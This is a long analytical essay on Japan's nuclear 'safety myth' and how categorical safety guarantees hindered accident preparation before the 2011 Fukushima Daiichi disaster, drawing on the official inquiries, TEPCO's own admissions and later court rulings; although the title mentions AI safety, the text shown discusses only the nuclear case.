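# The Japanese nuclear "safety myth" (anzen shinwa) and reassuring claims about AI safety

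## What the "safety myth" was

The "safety myth" (*anzen shinwa*) was the belief that a severe accident could not happen at a nuclear plant in Japan. Officials and the power industry upheld it for decades. A severe accident exceeds what a plant was designed to withstand and seriously damages the reactor core. One began on 11 March 2011 at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six reactors on the Pacific coast. At 14:46 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck. The three reactors then running shut down automatically, but the shaking had damaged the equipment that brought in power from the grid, so emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the generators, the seawater pumps and much of the wiring. Engineers call the resulting loss of all alternating-current power, from both the grid and the plant's own generators, a station blackout.

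A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most ways of removing that heat at Fukushima needed electricity. According to the timeline in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), core damage began in Unit 1 on the evening of 11 March, in Unit 3 on the morning of 13 March and in Unit 2 on the evening of 14 March. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. The plant released about a sixth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl had. About 150,000 people left their homes, 146,520 of them under government orders. In March, 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died from complications of the evacuation.

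### The institutions and the investigations

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and operated the plant. Two state bodies were supposed to keep it safe. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated the power companies. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), in the Cabinet Office, set safety guidelines and double-checked NISA's regulation.

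Several teams investigated the Fukushima accident. The Cabinet set up the first, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, on 24 May 2011 (*総括と提言*, "Summary and recommendations", the closing chapter of the committee's final report). The Diet, Japan's parliament, then passed a law to create its first inquiry independent of the ministries. The heads of its two houses appointed this commission in December 2011, with the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa as chair. The commission had the power to demand documents. It interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012.

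The civilian commission had no such powers. A think tank, the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, set it up under Koichi Kitazawa, a former president of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. It worked without TEPCO's cooperation and reported in early 2012. TEPCO and the Atomic Energy Society of Japan also ran their own inquiries. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a successor project, reviewed the civilian commission's lessons ten years after the accident.

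### What the belief was

The safety myth was the belief that a severe nuclear accident was impossible in Japan. The people who licensed, ran and inspected the plants upheld it publicly. Kazuto Suzuki, who wrote the opening and closing chapters of the ten-year review, explains it to newcomers a little more loosely, as the faith that "nuclear power plants are safe" (Suzuki, in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation*). Nearly everyone who runs a nuclear plant thinks it is safe in the sense of safe enough. The government's committee came closer when it described officials and utilities "thinking they would never ever face such a serious accident", and it blamed the safety myth by name, in a passage that The Japan Times quoted in *Obsession With Nuclear Safety Myth* (2012).

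The civilian commission proposed a two-level explanation for how such a strong belief could last, which Suzuki sets out in *Creating the "shape of this country"*. The "upper structure" was psychological, a social taboo on treating nuclear disaster as a real risk. The "lower structure" was the interests of the "nuclear village", the Japanese nickname for the ministries, power companies, manufacturers, academics and media that promoted nuclear power. The terms recall the Marxist superstructure and base, and the commission likewise held that the taboo rested on the interests. People could obey the taboo without sharing those interests or even knowing about them.

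*The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict 2014), a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article about the English edition of the civilian commission's report, traces the myth to the 1950s, when promoters of nuclear power faced a public that remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 had also poisoned a crew of Japanese fishermen with radiation, and more than 30 million people had signed a petition against nuclear weapons. Ordinary assurances would not have persuaded this public, so business leaders and officials promised complete safety. In time the companies and regulators came to believe the promise, so even if it began as a lie, it did not have to remain one. The towns that accepted plants had their own reasons to go along with it, since the plants brought jobs and subsidies to places that were losing population.

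The civilian commission judged that Japan had lost "great safety" by pursuing the public's "small peace of mind". Officials can give people peace of mind just by saying that nothing will happen, but protecting them in an accident takes plans, equipment and drills, all of which remind people that one might happen. The Diet commission's survey of evacuees, which drew 10,633 replies from households in twelve towns and villages, suggests that few people near the plant had been prepared. Fewer than 15 percent reported any training for a nuclear evacuation, and fewer than 10 percent reported that anyone had explained to them that an accident was possible. These figures are very low, even if losing their homes a year earlier may have coloured the respondents' memories.

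Readers of the civilian commission's report disagree about how much weight it gave the safety myth. According to Benedict, the commission called the myth the underlying cause of the disaster, whereas Suzuki lists the myth as one factor among several.

The Diet commission described a similar belief without using the term "safety myth" in the main text of its English summary, or *anzen shinwa* in the foreword and conclusions of the Japanese original, the National Diet of Japan's *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*. In the Japanese foreword, Kurokawa wrote that the government and TEPCO had promoted nuclear power on the premise that it was safe and that accidents would not happen in Japan. In the English summary, the commission wrote that regulators and operators had "consistently and loudly maintained" that "the safety of nuclear power is guaranteed".

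The two versions differ on what caused what. In the English summary, regulators and operators shared an interest in avoiding shutdowns and lawsuits because they had given the guarantee. In the Japanese report, they held to the premise that the plants were safe to begin with because they wanted to avoid shutdowns and lawsuits. Someone who reads only the Japanese could reasonably take the guarantee for a symptom of the trouble, rather than one of its causes as in the English. Probably the guarantee and the shared interest reinforced each other.

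### The myth before 2011

Sassa, who headed a security division at the National Police Agency in 1974, gives the fullest account of the myth's earlier history in *Japan's Disastrous "Safety Myth"*. It begins with the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955, which established that peaceful uses of nuclear power were acceptable. In Sassa's view, successive governments then defended that principle by denying that there was any danger. Sassa had warned the authorities to no effect and, writing after Fukushima, plainly still resented it, but the anecdotes are specific.

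The first concerns the *Mutsu*, a nuclear-powered ship that left port for a test voyage in 1974, getting past a blockade of fishing boats as a typhoon approached. During the voyage, a design flaw in the reactor's shielding let out a small amount of radiation. Some lead plating would have dealt with it, but the testers had assumed that nothing would go wrong and had brought no materials for a leak. They plugged it with borates mixed into sticky rice meant for the evening meal. In Tokyo, the head of the Science and Technology Agency (STA), which supervised the project, had a red telephone on his desk for the captain's first report of any trouble, but it never rang, and the STA and the police learned of the leak from the television news. Sassa writes that the government did nothing afterwards to improve its handling of nuclear emergencies and did not even carry out a general check for defects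 at other nuclear facilities.

After the Kobe earthquake in January 1995, the STA's new head, Makiko Tanaka, asked whether nuclear plants could withstand earthquakes and proposed surveys to find out. Local authorities feared that a survey would start rumours and help the antinuclear movement. They answered that there was no chance of earthquakes posing a threat, and the cabinet backed them. In December, molten sodium leaked and caught fire at Monju, a prototype fast-breeder reactor. An STA official told the press that this was a *jishō*, an "occurrence". Under the agency's rules, an "incident" required death or injury and an "accident" required a machine that had broken down or burned, so a sodium leak was neither. Sassa objected that the word put a reactor fire in the same class as thunderstorms, as though nobody were responsible for it. The official later sent Sassa a handwritten letter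 explaining that the word was correct because it was in the rules.

Neither episode killed anyone, but the accident at Tokaimura did. On 30 September 1999, workers at a uranium-processing plant run by JCO used a bucket to fill a tank with about seven times the permitted amount of uranium, setting off a chain reaction that killed two of them. The authorities advised 300,000 people to stay indoors. A year later, The Japan Times reported that at least 439 people had been exposed to radiation (*Time to reassess the nuclear energy option*, 2000).

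After the Tokaimura accident, officials disowned the myth. In its final report, delivered on 24 December 1999, an investigating committee set up by the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) told Japan to drop the long-held myth that nuclear operations were "absolutely safe", as The Japan Times reported in *Drop nuclear safety myth, institute precautions* (1999). Nuke Info Tokyo's *Few Safety Improvements Seen Since JCO Accident* quotes the committee in translation: "We must discard the 'myth of nuclear safety'", along with "idealist slogans about 'absolute safety'". The government had already responded to the committee's interim proposals by amending the law on reactors, passing a new law on nuclear emergencies and adding money to the budget, according to the NSC's official outline of the report, *ウラン加工工場臨界事故調査委員会 報告の概要* (1999).

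This partly conflicts with the Diet commission's picture of regulators who "consistently" guaranteed safety, because one of the two regulatory bodies had said the opposite in print more than eleven years before Fukushima. But the NSC gave up the slogan and kept at least one of the assumptions that went with it. After the accident at JCO, which made fuel, some people argued that it had no bearing on power plants, as Nuke Info Tokyo noted with annoyance. The NSC had held since 1993 that plants need not prepare for a long station blackout, and the Diet commission found that this position was still in force in March 2011.

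### Improbability, ignorance and capture

The NSC's 1993 position shows how the myth differs from a claim that an accident is improbable. The NSC reasoned that a blackout was unlikely and that plants could endure one well enough, so nobody had to consider a prolonged one. (The Japanese report attributes this to the NSC; the English summary names NISA.) An engineer can reasonably call an accident unlikely, estimate its probability, check the estimate, and then ask how bad the accident would be. Calling an accident unlikely admits that it can happen, so the engineer can plan for it without contradiction. The NSC went wrong in the last step of its reasoning, where it treated a small chance as a reason to plan as if there were none. Regulators who take that step behave as believers in the myth would, whatever probability they assign to an accident.

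The safety myth also differs from honest ignorance. When TEPCO applied to build the first three reactors in the late 1960s, seismology was young and the area seemed to have little seismic activity. The designers therefore assumed a maximum ground acceleration of 265 gal, roughly a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. By 2008 TEPCO was using 600 gal in its reassessment. The first figure was far too low, but the designers had based it on the science available at the time.

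After the accident, TEPCO said the tsunami was *sōteigai*, "beyond expectations". The word literally means "outside what was assumed", so it can describe even a hazard that planners knew about but left out. The Diet commission rejected TEPCO's claim because both NISA and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. However, Suzuki reports that a court later held that TEPCO's managers could not have predicted such a huge wave.

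Regulatory capture, finally, is a state in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to oversee. Suzuki, who credits the idea to the economist George Stigler, explains that companies know more than the regulator about the technology and conditions on site, and use that advantage to steer the regulator and weaken its rules. The blackout decision is also an example of this. The Diet commission found that the regulators had got the power companies to write the justification for not considering a long blackout. This doesn't show whether anyone involved thought a severe accident was impossible, because a captured regulator could know that the danger is real and keep quiet.

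The belief can also exist without regulatory capture. No power company was pressuring anyone over the *Mutsu* in 1974. The Japan Nuclear Ship Development Agency ran the tests under the supervision of the Science and Technology Agency (STA), and they were so sure nothing would go wrong that they took many reporters aboard.

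## How guarantees of safety blocked preparation

A company that calls its product safe enough can keep making it safer, as carmakers do every year, but one that calls its product completely safe has trouble justifying further protection, because it has said that accidents cannot happen. This problem was central to the civilian commission's explanation of Fukushima. As Benedict summarises it, power companies were reluctant to carry out upgrades or drills because they believed the public would abandon nuclear power if either revealed that the plants were not absolutely safe.

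The argument is that the public accepted nuclear plants because officials and companies guaranteed that they were safe. A new safeguard would imply that the guarantee had been false, and admitting that could bring lawsuits, shutdowns and alarm in the host towns. So companies and regulators refused new safeguards, delayed them or left them voluntary, and neither the plant nor its neighbours were ready when the accident came. The evidence that preparations were missing is very strong, but the strength of the evidence about why varies a good deal from case to case.

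### Why a new safeguard looked like a confession

Preparation was blocked partly because a licence was treated as a guarantee of safety. The Asia Pacific Initiative review calls the Japanese approach "homework style" regulation: the regulator sets tasks, and completing them guarantees that the plant is "safe". The alternative is to set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and let the operator work out how to meet it. The operator can then adopt a better method without implying that anyone was wrong before, whereas adding a task to the homework leads people to doubt the guarantee already given.

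Atsuyuki Suzuki (not the Kazuto Suzuki of the ten-year review), who chaired the NSC in 2008, described the same difficulty to the government's investigators. In *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of their final report, he said winning local approval for a reactor takes at least ten years from the first explanation to the community. He said technology advances during that time, but a company that adopts the advances may have to tell residents something different from what it first told them. He called the priority of local sentiment a "typically Japanese reality".

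Lawsuits made the difficulty worse. Opponents of nuclear power had sued to annul reactor permits, and the government had defended the permits by explaining which accidents the designs covered and why that was enough. People involved told the government's committee that when officials considered compulsory measures against worse accidents in the early 1990s, some objected that such a rule would mean the existing regulations had gaps and the existing plants had defects. That would contradict what the government had told the judges.

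Kitamura (2013), in *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?*, an industry insider's account, says that the lawsuits trapped supporters of nuclear power in a myth that ruled out proposing additional safety measures. If so, people who sued because they thought the plants were dangerous made it harder to improve them. But the lawsuits could only have this effect because the defence was that the plants were already safe. If the government had admitted some remaining risk, proposing new measures would have contradicted its position much less.

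The fear of shutdowns also had some basis. In 2002 TEPCO disclosed that it had covered up problems found in inspections. By 15 April 2003 all its reactors were shut down, and the company later had to drop plans to burn plutonium fuel at two of them, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). TEPCO suffered these setbacks because it had hidden problems. They show that losing the public's trust harmed the company, but they are much weaker evidence that admitting a risk and fixing it would have done so too.

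### What companies and regulators left undone

Engineers protect a reactor with successive layers of safety measures, an approach called defence in depth. They plan each layer on the assumption that the one before it may fail. TEPCO describes five layers. The first three are meant to prevent faults, stop a fault from becoming an accident, and stop an accident from damaging the core. The fourth is meant to limit the consequences if the core is damaged anyway, and the fifth is emergency response outside the plant. Someone who promises that a severe accident cannot happen can still support the first three layers, but the promise implies that the last two are unnecessary.

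The clearest case is emergency response outside the plant, where investigators documented both the missing preparation and its cause, the earlier assurances of safety. In 2006 the NSC began revising its disaster guidelines to fit new international standards. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that the NSC held back because officials had repeatedly assured residents that nuclear power was safe, and it feared residents might wonder why they now needed more protection. The NSC also feared that residents' worries would strengthen opposition to the plutonium fuel programme. It never adopted the standards in any substantial way and was still reviewing the guidelines when the accident happened.

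Rules for severe accidents inside the plant are a nearly as clear example, although other motives also played a part. In 1991 an NSC panel said that operators should plan for such accidents using their own "technical competency" and "expertise", and that the authorities need not regulate the details. Operators could then make some preparations without officials having to admit that the existing rules were inadequate. Under this arrangement, TEPCO added vents for relieving pressure in the containment vessels and connections that let reactors share emergency generators between 1994 and 2002.

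But these measures assumed that an accident would start inside the plant, with a broken pipe or an operator's mistake. They left out earthquakes and tsunami, although both are common in Japan. The Diet commission also found that some of the equipment for severe accidents was less robust than the equipment for normal operation. TEPCO stopped adding equipment for severe accidents after 2002.

Japanese officials knew that other countries were going further. In March 2007 a panel was preparing Japan's response to a draft safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One of the panel's papers noted that the draft covered fires, earthquakes and floods, whereas Japan covered only internal events. Japan's comments on the draft, sent the next month, did not mention this difference, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*.

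In October 2008 the five NSC commissioners met four outside experts to discuss a new reactor at Tomari, in Hokkaido. One expert, Toshio Fujishiro, suggested that accident plans should properly account for earthquakes. A NISA official replied that the challenges were great and that the agency would tackle them in the long term. The group never met again. When its opinions came before the NSC in January 2009, the commissioners did not discuss the point about external events such as earthquakes, and Suzuki said only that they would like to return to the opinions in future.

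In 2010, regulators began to favour making severe-accident measures compulsory. The Federation of Electric Power Companies, the industry's lobby, pressed them to slow down. According to the Diet commission, the companies wanted to reduce the risk of lawsuits and to avoid modifying reactors already in operation. TEPCO later confirmed the fear of lawsuits and named a case over the permit for the Ikata plant in western Japan. It added that the federation had also worried about paying for measures whose cost was out of proportion to their benefit, a worry that companies could have had even if they had never guaranteed safety.

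Some officials also sincerely thought the measures unnecessary. In the early 1990s, estimates put the chance of a severe accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, a hundred times lower than the international target for existing reactors. But the methods of the time dealt with failures inside the plant, so the estimates were of very little use for judging the risk to a plant on a coast exposed to tsunami. Suzuki also gave the government's committee more mundane reasons: there were no plans for new reactors when the experts reported, and the NSC was busy rechecking whether the old ones could withstand earthquakes.

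### Blackouts, terrorists and the list of risks

The decision that plants need not prepare for a long station blackout is harder to attribute to the guarantee of safety. The NSC must have taken the original position in 1993, as the Japanese report says, because NISA did not exist until 2001. The companies wrote the justification afterwards, at the regulators' request. The Diet commission learned this only after it used its legal power to demand documents, because NISA had failed to answer several earlier requests. The evidence shows that the conclusion came before the analysis, but not that anyone reached it to protect the guarantee.

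TEPCO had a warning at Fukushima Daiichi in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe flooded a generator room and disabled an emergency diesel generator. Three later accidents abroad gave it more reasons to reconsider its preparations. A flood at Le Blayais in France cut off power in December 1999. In March 2001, a power-line fault and a failed diesel generator caused a station blackout at Maanshan in Taiwan. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 flooded the seawater pumps at Madras in India.

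TEPCO says that it examined the cause of each accident and not the consequences. After Maanshan, it reported that its own inspections and maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely, and the regulators accepted the report. The company could have asked what its operators would do if they lost power for any reason. It gives three reasons for responding passively to the French flood: new measures would cost money, they would create work, and admitting that something worse than the design allowed for could happen might lead to the plant losing its permit or being shut down for a long time. So by 1999 at the latest, the fear of contradiction was helping to keep the blackout assumption in place, along with reluctance to spend money and effort.

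The American anti-terrorism measures are the weakest example of safety guarantees blocking preparation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for losing a large part of the site to fire or explosion. Section B.5.b of the order required plants to have ways to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool even then. The Diet commission found that NISA had not passed the measures on to TEPCO, and judged that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so and TEPCO had acted on them. TEPCO says only that the measures might have slowed the accident and made it somewhat less severe, because they resembled what its workers had to improvise in 2011, such as pumping in water from fire engines and powering instruments with temporary batteries.

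Nobody has shown that NISA or TEPCO kept B.5.b out because adopting it would have embarrassed them. TEPCO says its staff visited American plants without realising anything had changed, and missed the significance of published reports that mentioned the measures. The company also believed that terrorism would not occur in Japan. That belief resembles the safety myth, but a company can hold it without having guaranteed safety to anyone.

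The Diet commission found that TEPCO's internal list of risks similarly never included severe accidents. When managers met to discuss the risks of nuclear power, they discussed losing public trust and falls in the reactors' operating rates. TEPCO told the commission that the department at the plant was responsible for nuclear safety, so the central risk meetings did not record it. This explanation has some merit, since large companies do divide up their work. But it meant that the people who controlled the budget kept a list of risks that included public alarm but not a meltdown. TEPCO (2012) added, in a policy paper for its own reform, that its risk management committee had discussed tsunami only as a licensing risk.

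### What was missing in March 2011

TEPCO's manual for severe accidents was based on the assumption that operators could read the control room instruments, but the blackout had cut the power to them. To lower the pressure in Unit 1, workers had to open vents by torchlight as radiation rose, using a manual with parts of the diagrams missing. They had no instructions or training for running the unit's emergency condenser, a cooling system, in those conditions. Kitamura says that the plant's staff did not know how to operate the fire pumps, because contractors had always operated them. The National Diet of Japan's commission concluded that, given these gaps in training and preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once all power was gone.

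Emergency preparations outside the plant were no better. The earthquake cut power to the off-site emergency centre, and only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors still worked. The prefecture's disaster plan had not allowed for a natural disaster that caused a nuclear one. The government's large annual drills left out severe accidents, and the commission judged that officials ran them for show. Kitamura writes that the organisers choreographed drills around how long they wanted them to last and who was available.

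On the evening of 11 March the government ordered everyone within three kilometres of the plant to leave. At that point only a fifth of the host town's residents knew there had been an accident. Within a day the government extended the zone to ten kilometres and then to twenty, and many people had to move again each time. About half the residents of the town of Namie fled temporarily to places with high radiation. Hospitals and nursing homes struggled to find transport and beds for their patients, which an evacuation plan is meant to arrange. Some of the 60 patients who died that month would probably have died even with a good plan, because the tsunami had wrecked roads and telephone lines and many of the patients were gravely ill.

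Few of these people had been trained or warned, judging by the Diet commission's survey of evacuees. In March and April 2012, the commission mailed questionnaires to 21,000 households chosen at random from about 55,000 in the evacuation zones, and about half replied.

Besides relying on memory, such a survey may overrepresent angry people, and the households that did not reply could have been much better informed. But even if all of those households had been trained, more than 40 percent of the whole sample would have had no training, because fewer than 15 percent of those who replied reported any. And an explanation that residents could not remember a year after fleeing their homes was not much use as preparation. The survey can't show why residents had not been trained, so we need evidence from inside the organisations responsible.

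### What TEPCO admitted

Critics attacked TEPCO's internal report of June 2012 as self-justification from beginning to end, and the company set up a reform task force that September. In its reform policy a month later, TEPCO admitted why it had done so little about severe accidents. It had feared that new measures would make people living nearby think something was wrong with the plants, and would strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. It had also feared that admitting the measures were needed would hurt it in court, and had a "latent fear" that its reactors would have to stop until the measures were ready. These reasons closely match the civilian commission's argument against TEPCO.

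In its fuller plan of March 2013, TEPCO still described those fears, but it mainly concluded that the nuclear department had prepared badly because it assumed "that safety was already guaranteed" and because managers cared most about keeping the reactors running. Managers may leave out a new safeguard because they believe the plants are safe and see no need for it, or because they have doubts but don't dare to act on them. A large company can easily employ both kinds of manager, and TEPCO offers evidence of both without saying which mattered more.

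These confessions deserve some skepticism. By then TEPCO needed to look contrite, and it blamed much of the failure on "former" management. It is also easier to admit to a mistaken culture than to saving money. But TEPCO did admit to thinking about money, and it had little reason to invent the rest when it faced huge compensation claims. Its account of the lawsuits also agrees with what the Diet commission had already found.

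The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident supports the simpler part of this account, that Japan was complacent. In the foreword, Director General Yukiya Amano named as a major factor the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. He wrote that operators accepted this assumption and neither regulators nor the government challenged it, so the country was not prepared. The claim that people saw a need to prepare but held back for fear of contradicting themselves rests mainly on the Japanese evidence.

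### Four conditions

None of the investigations set out its argument as a list of conditions. The following four are a reconstruction from their findings:

1. **Categorical assurance.** People responsible for a technology tell the public that a certain kind of disaster cannot happen, and not merely that it is unlikely.
2. **Dependence.** The technology's acceptance, its permits or its defence in court depends on that assurance.
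3. **Contradiction.** Preparing for the disaster would imply, to the people who received the assurance, that it was false.
4. **Omission for that reason.** The people responsible leave out or delay the preparation at least partly because of what it would imply.

Whether the third condition holds depends on how people would interpret the safeguard, which depends on what they have heard before. Installing sprinklers doesn't embarrass a builder, for example, because builders don't promise that a building cannot burn. The fourth condition doesn't require the contradiction to be the only motive, since safeguards nearly always cost money as well and hardly any case would then qualify.

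The NSC's delay over emergency planning and the industry's campaign against compulsory severe-accident measures meet all four conditions. The blackout assumption meets them from the time of the foreign accidents, when TEPCO had reason to reconsider it but was afraid to. The 1993 decision itself may not meet them. The list of risks shows that managers worried about public trust, but not that they kept meltdowns off the list to protect that trust. On the present evidence, B.5.b fails the fourth condition, because TEPCO had not noticed the measures and so could hardly have rejected them for fear of what they implied.

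## Whether the safety myth explains the accident

Guarantees of safety blocked some preparations, but they may not explain the accident. If TEPCO could not have foreseen the tsunami, the myth isn't needed to explain why the plant was not ready for it. Even if it could have, Japanese culture or the ordinary wish to save money might explain the neglect better than the myth does.

### What TEPCO knew about tsunami

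Two publications in 2002 addressed how large a tsunami could hit Fukushima. In February the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights, which TEPCO applied on the assumption that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima. In July the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion warned in a long-term forecast that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause a tsunami anywhere along a stretch of the Japan Trench that included the sea off Fukushima.

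TEPCO's civil engineers did not decide to use the forecast until around December 2007, after NISA had told the companies to recheck their plants against a revised guide. *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama's chapter in the ten-year review, reconstructs what happened next. Most of the evidence became public during the criminal trial of TEPCO's executives between 2017 and 2019, so the 2012 commissions did not have it.

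In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that the earthquake in the forecast could send waves up to 15.7 metres high against the plant, which stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. The civil engineers began to plan a breakwater and a seawall, but their superiors were sceptical. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department and later ran the plant during the accident, thought that academics could call such a wave possible without giving engineers enough reason to design for it. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that protecting the plant against 15.7 metres had seemed unrealistic, and admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds for this view. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast. TEPCO would keep its old estimate of the tsunami height until the results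 came in.

Everything else then had to wait for the study. In July 2009 the civil engineers proposed forming a team from several departments to work out countermeasures. Another manager objected that they could not trouble busy manufacturers with a water level that nobody had settled, and the civil engineers' own manager had to agree. TEPCO had built no new defences by the time the tsunami came.

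Okuyama mainly blames the distance between the civil engineers and the reactor engineers, who held the important jobs and knew little about tsunami. The civil engineers so rarely spoke to senior managers that their own manager encouraged them to take up smoking to meet people in the smoking room. This distance could have existed without any guarantee of safety. An episode from 3 March 2011, eight days before the accident, looks more like the safety myth. Education ministry officials showed the power companies a draft forecast that mentioned repeated huge tsunami on the coasts of Miyagi and Fukushima. TEPCO asked them to change the wording in case people misused it, and within days the ministry had added that there was not enough data to be sure. TEPCO was worried about what the public would conclude from a warning, which the civilian commission said was a habit of the industry.

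### What the courts decided

Kurokawa wrote in the Diet commission's summary that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". The courts have mostly disagreed. In February 2016 lawyers acting as prosecutors charged Muto, another former vice president and former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata with negligence resulting in death and injury. Two courts acquitted them. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals on 5 March 2025. The acquittals became final a week later, so the trial ended with nobody held criminally responsible (The Japan Times, 2025). In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a legal commentary on the decision, Maeda (2025) considers it the expected result under Japanese case law on negligence.

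Shareholders initially won their lawsuit in July 2022, when the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen. The court found that they "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025.

The two courts disagreed about the 2002 forecast, according to law professor Hamabe's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*. The District Court thought it was scientifically credible, while the High Court stressed that seismologists were uncertain and that the government's own disaster planners had not adopted it. Hamabe prefers the District Court's ruling because the executives had received the warning and then looked for other experts who would justify waiting. Hiroyuki Kawai, a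 lawyer for the shareholders, complained that nobody could ever be liable under the High Court's reasoning, since nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunami (IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court.

Evacuees who sued the state have lost. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the government was not responsible. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that it did not matter whether the tsunami was foreseeable, because the evidence did not show that an order from the minister would have prevented the accident (a summary on the Ministry of Justice's website). The Supreme Court made this judgment and seven others final on 22 January 2026, according to an education ministry list of the lawsuits.

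The Osaka District Court followed the same reasoning about the state on 2 September 2026, but it ordered TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs a total of about 90 million yen (Xinhua's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026)). Awards like this don't establish that TEPCO should have foreseen the tsunami, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for accident damage without proof of carelessness. The exception is when something like an abnormally large natural disaster caused the accident.

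These cases settle who must pay or go to prison, not how carefully a company should prepare. A criminal court should hesitate to convict managers who doubted a disputed forecast, and even civil judges must decide whether particular people broke a duty. Someone protecting a reactor has to take much smaller chances seriously. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) points out that geologists knew a similar tsunami had struck the same area in 869, and that their data suggested one came about every thousand years. If such a flood would melt a reactor's core, the yearly risk of core damage is at least one in a thousand. That is ten times the international target for existing reactors, and it adds up to about 4 percent over forty years.

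Whether or not the forecast was sound, TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a flooded site could lose all power. They could have prepared for a blackout without knowing how likely the wave was, by storing batteries and training operators to work without instruments. Doubts about causation are more reasonable for a seawall than for these measures. The 2011 earthquake released about thirty times as much energy as a magnitude 8 earthquake, so a wall designed for the forecast might have failed, but batteries and evacuation plans are useful whatever causes the blackout. The safety myth therefore explains the missing accident preparations much better than it explains the missing wall.

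### "Made in Japan"

In the preface to the English summary, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He wrote that its fundamental causes included "our reflexive obedience; our reluctance to question authority", groupism and insularity, and that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. On this view, the safety myth is a product of Japanese culture, and countries with other habits face little risk from it.

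Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University who specialises in Japan, objected to blaming culture, arguing in the *Financial Times* in July 2012 that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it.

The conclusions of the National Diet of Japan's commission partly answer Curtis's complaint. The commission traced the root causes to the organisational and regulatory systems "that supported faulty rationales for decisions and actions", and it recommended changing those systems, for instance by having a permanent parliamentary committee supervise the regulator. It therefore did hold institutions responsible. But it largely spared individuals, because it denied in the same passage that the root causes lay in any specific person's competence, and Kurokawa wrote that the goal was not to lay blame. The commission had a decent reason for this, since new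 people in the same system would probably fail too, but Curtis's complaint still applies to its treatment of individuals.

There is some evidence for the cultural explanation. When one of TEPCO's civil engineers took the 2009 proposal to a meeting without first winning over the other departments in private, his manager told him off and said this was how things went in Japan. On 14 March 2011 TEPCO's president, who had studied economics, overruled the engineers about what to do first at Unit 2 and told Yoshida to follow the advice of the NSC's chairman. But two days earlier, Yoshida had been ordered to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1 because the prime minister had not approved it, and he had kept pumping. The civil engineers were not especially obedient either, since they kept asking for countermeasures after Muto's decision.

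Managers outside Japan also overrule engineers. Okuyama compares TEPCO's 2008 decision to what happened the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, an American rocket manufacturer, opposed launching in cold weather because they distrusted the rubber seals. A senior executive told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Japanese manners therefore don't explain very well why TEPCO's managers set their experts aside, though they probably shaped how the managers did it.

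### Cause or symptom

Even if Japanese officials had always said that a severe accident was unlikely but possible, TEPCO would still have had to pay for seawalls, opponents would still have sued, and the regulators would still have relied on the companies for expertise. Some of the neglect would surely have happened anyway.

The safety myth seems to explain some of the companies' and regulators' failures better than others. A complete manual for the vents and new guidelines for emergencies outside the plant would have cost little next to a seawall, so saving money is a poor explanation for the lack of either. The incomplete manual looks like it was written by people who never expected to use the vents, and the NSC held back the guidelines because of the guarantee of safety. The myth isn't needed to explain why TEPCO didn't build the seawall, since the wall was expensive and the managers doubted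 the forecast.

Lawsuits and regulatory capture are harder to separate from the myth. New rules were risky in court largely because of the guarantee of safety, which also gave regulators their own reason to agree with the industry, even when it didn't pressure them. The myth probably began as a result of these interests and later caused neglect itself.

The Onagawa plant, further north on the same coast, was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres, but all three of its reactors shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric Power, had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and one of its outside power lines kept working. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2014, Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati credited the company's safety culture, and especially Yanosuke Hirai, a vice president who had insisted on protection against tsunami.

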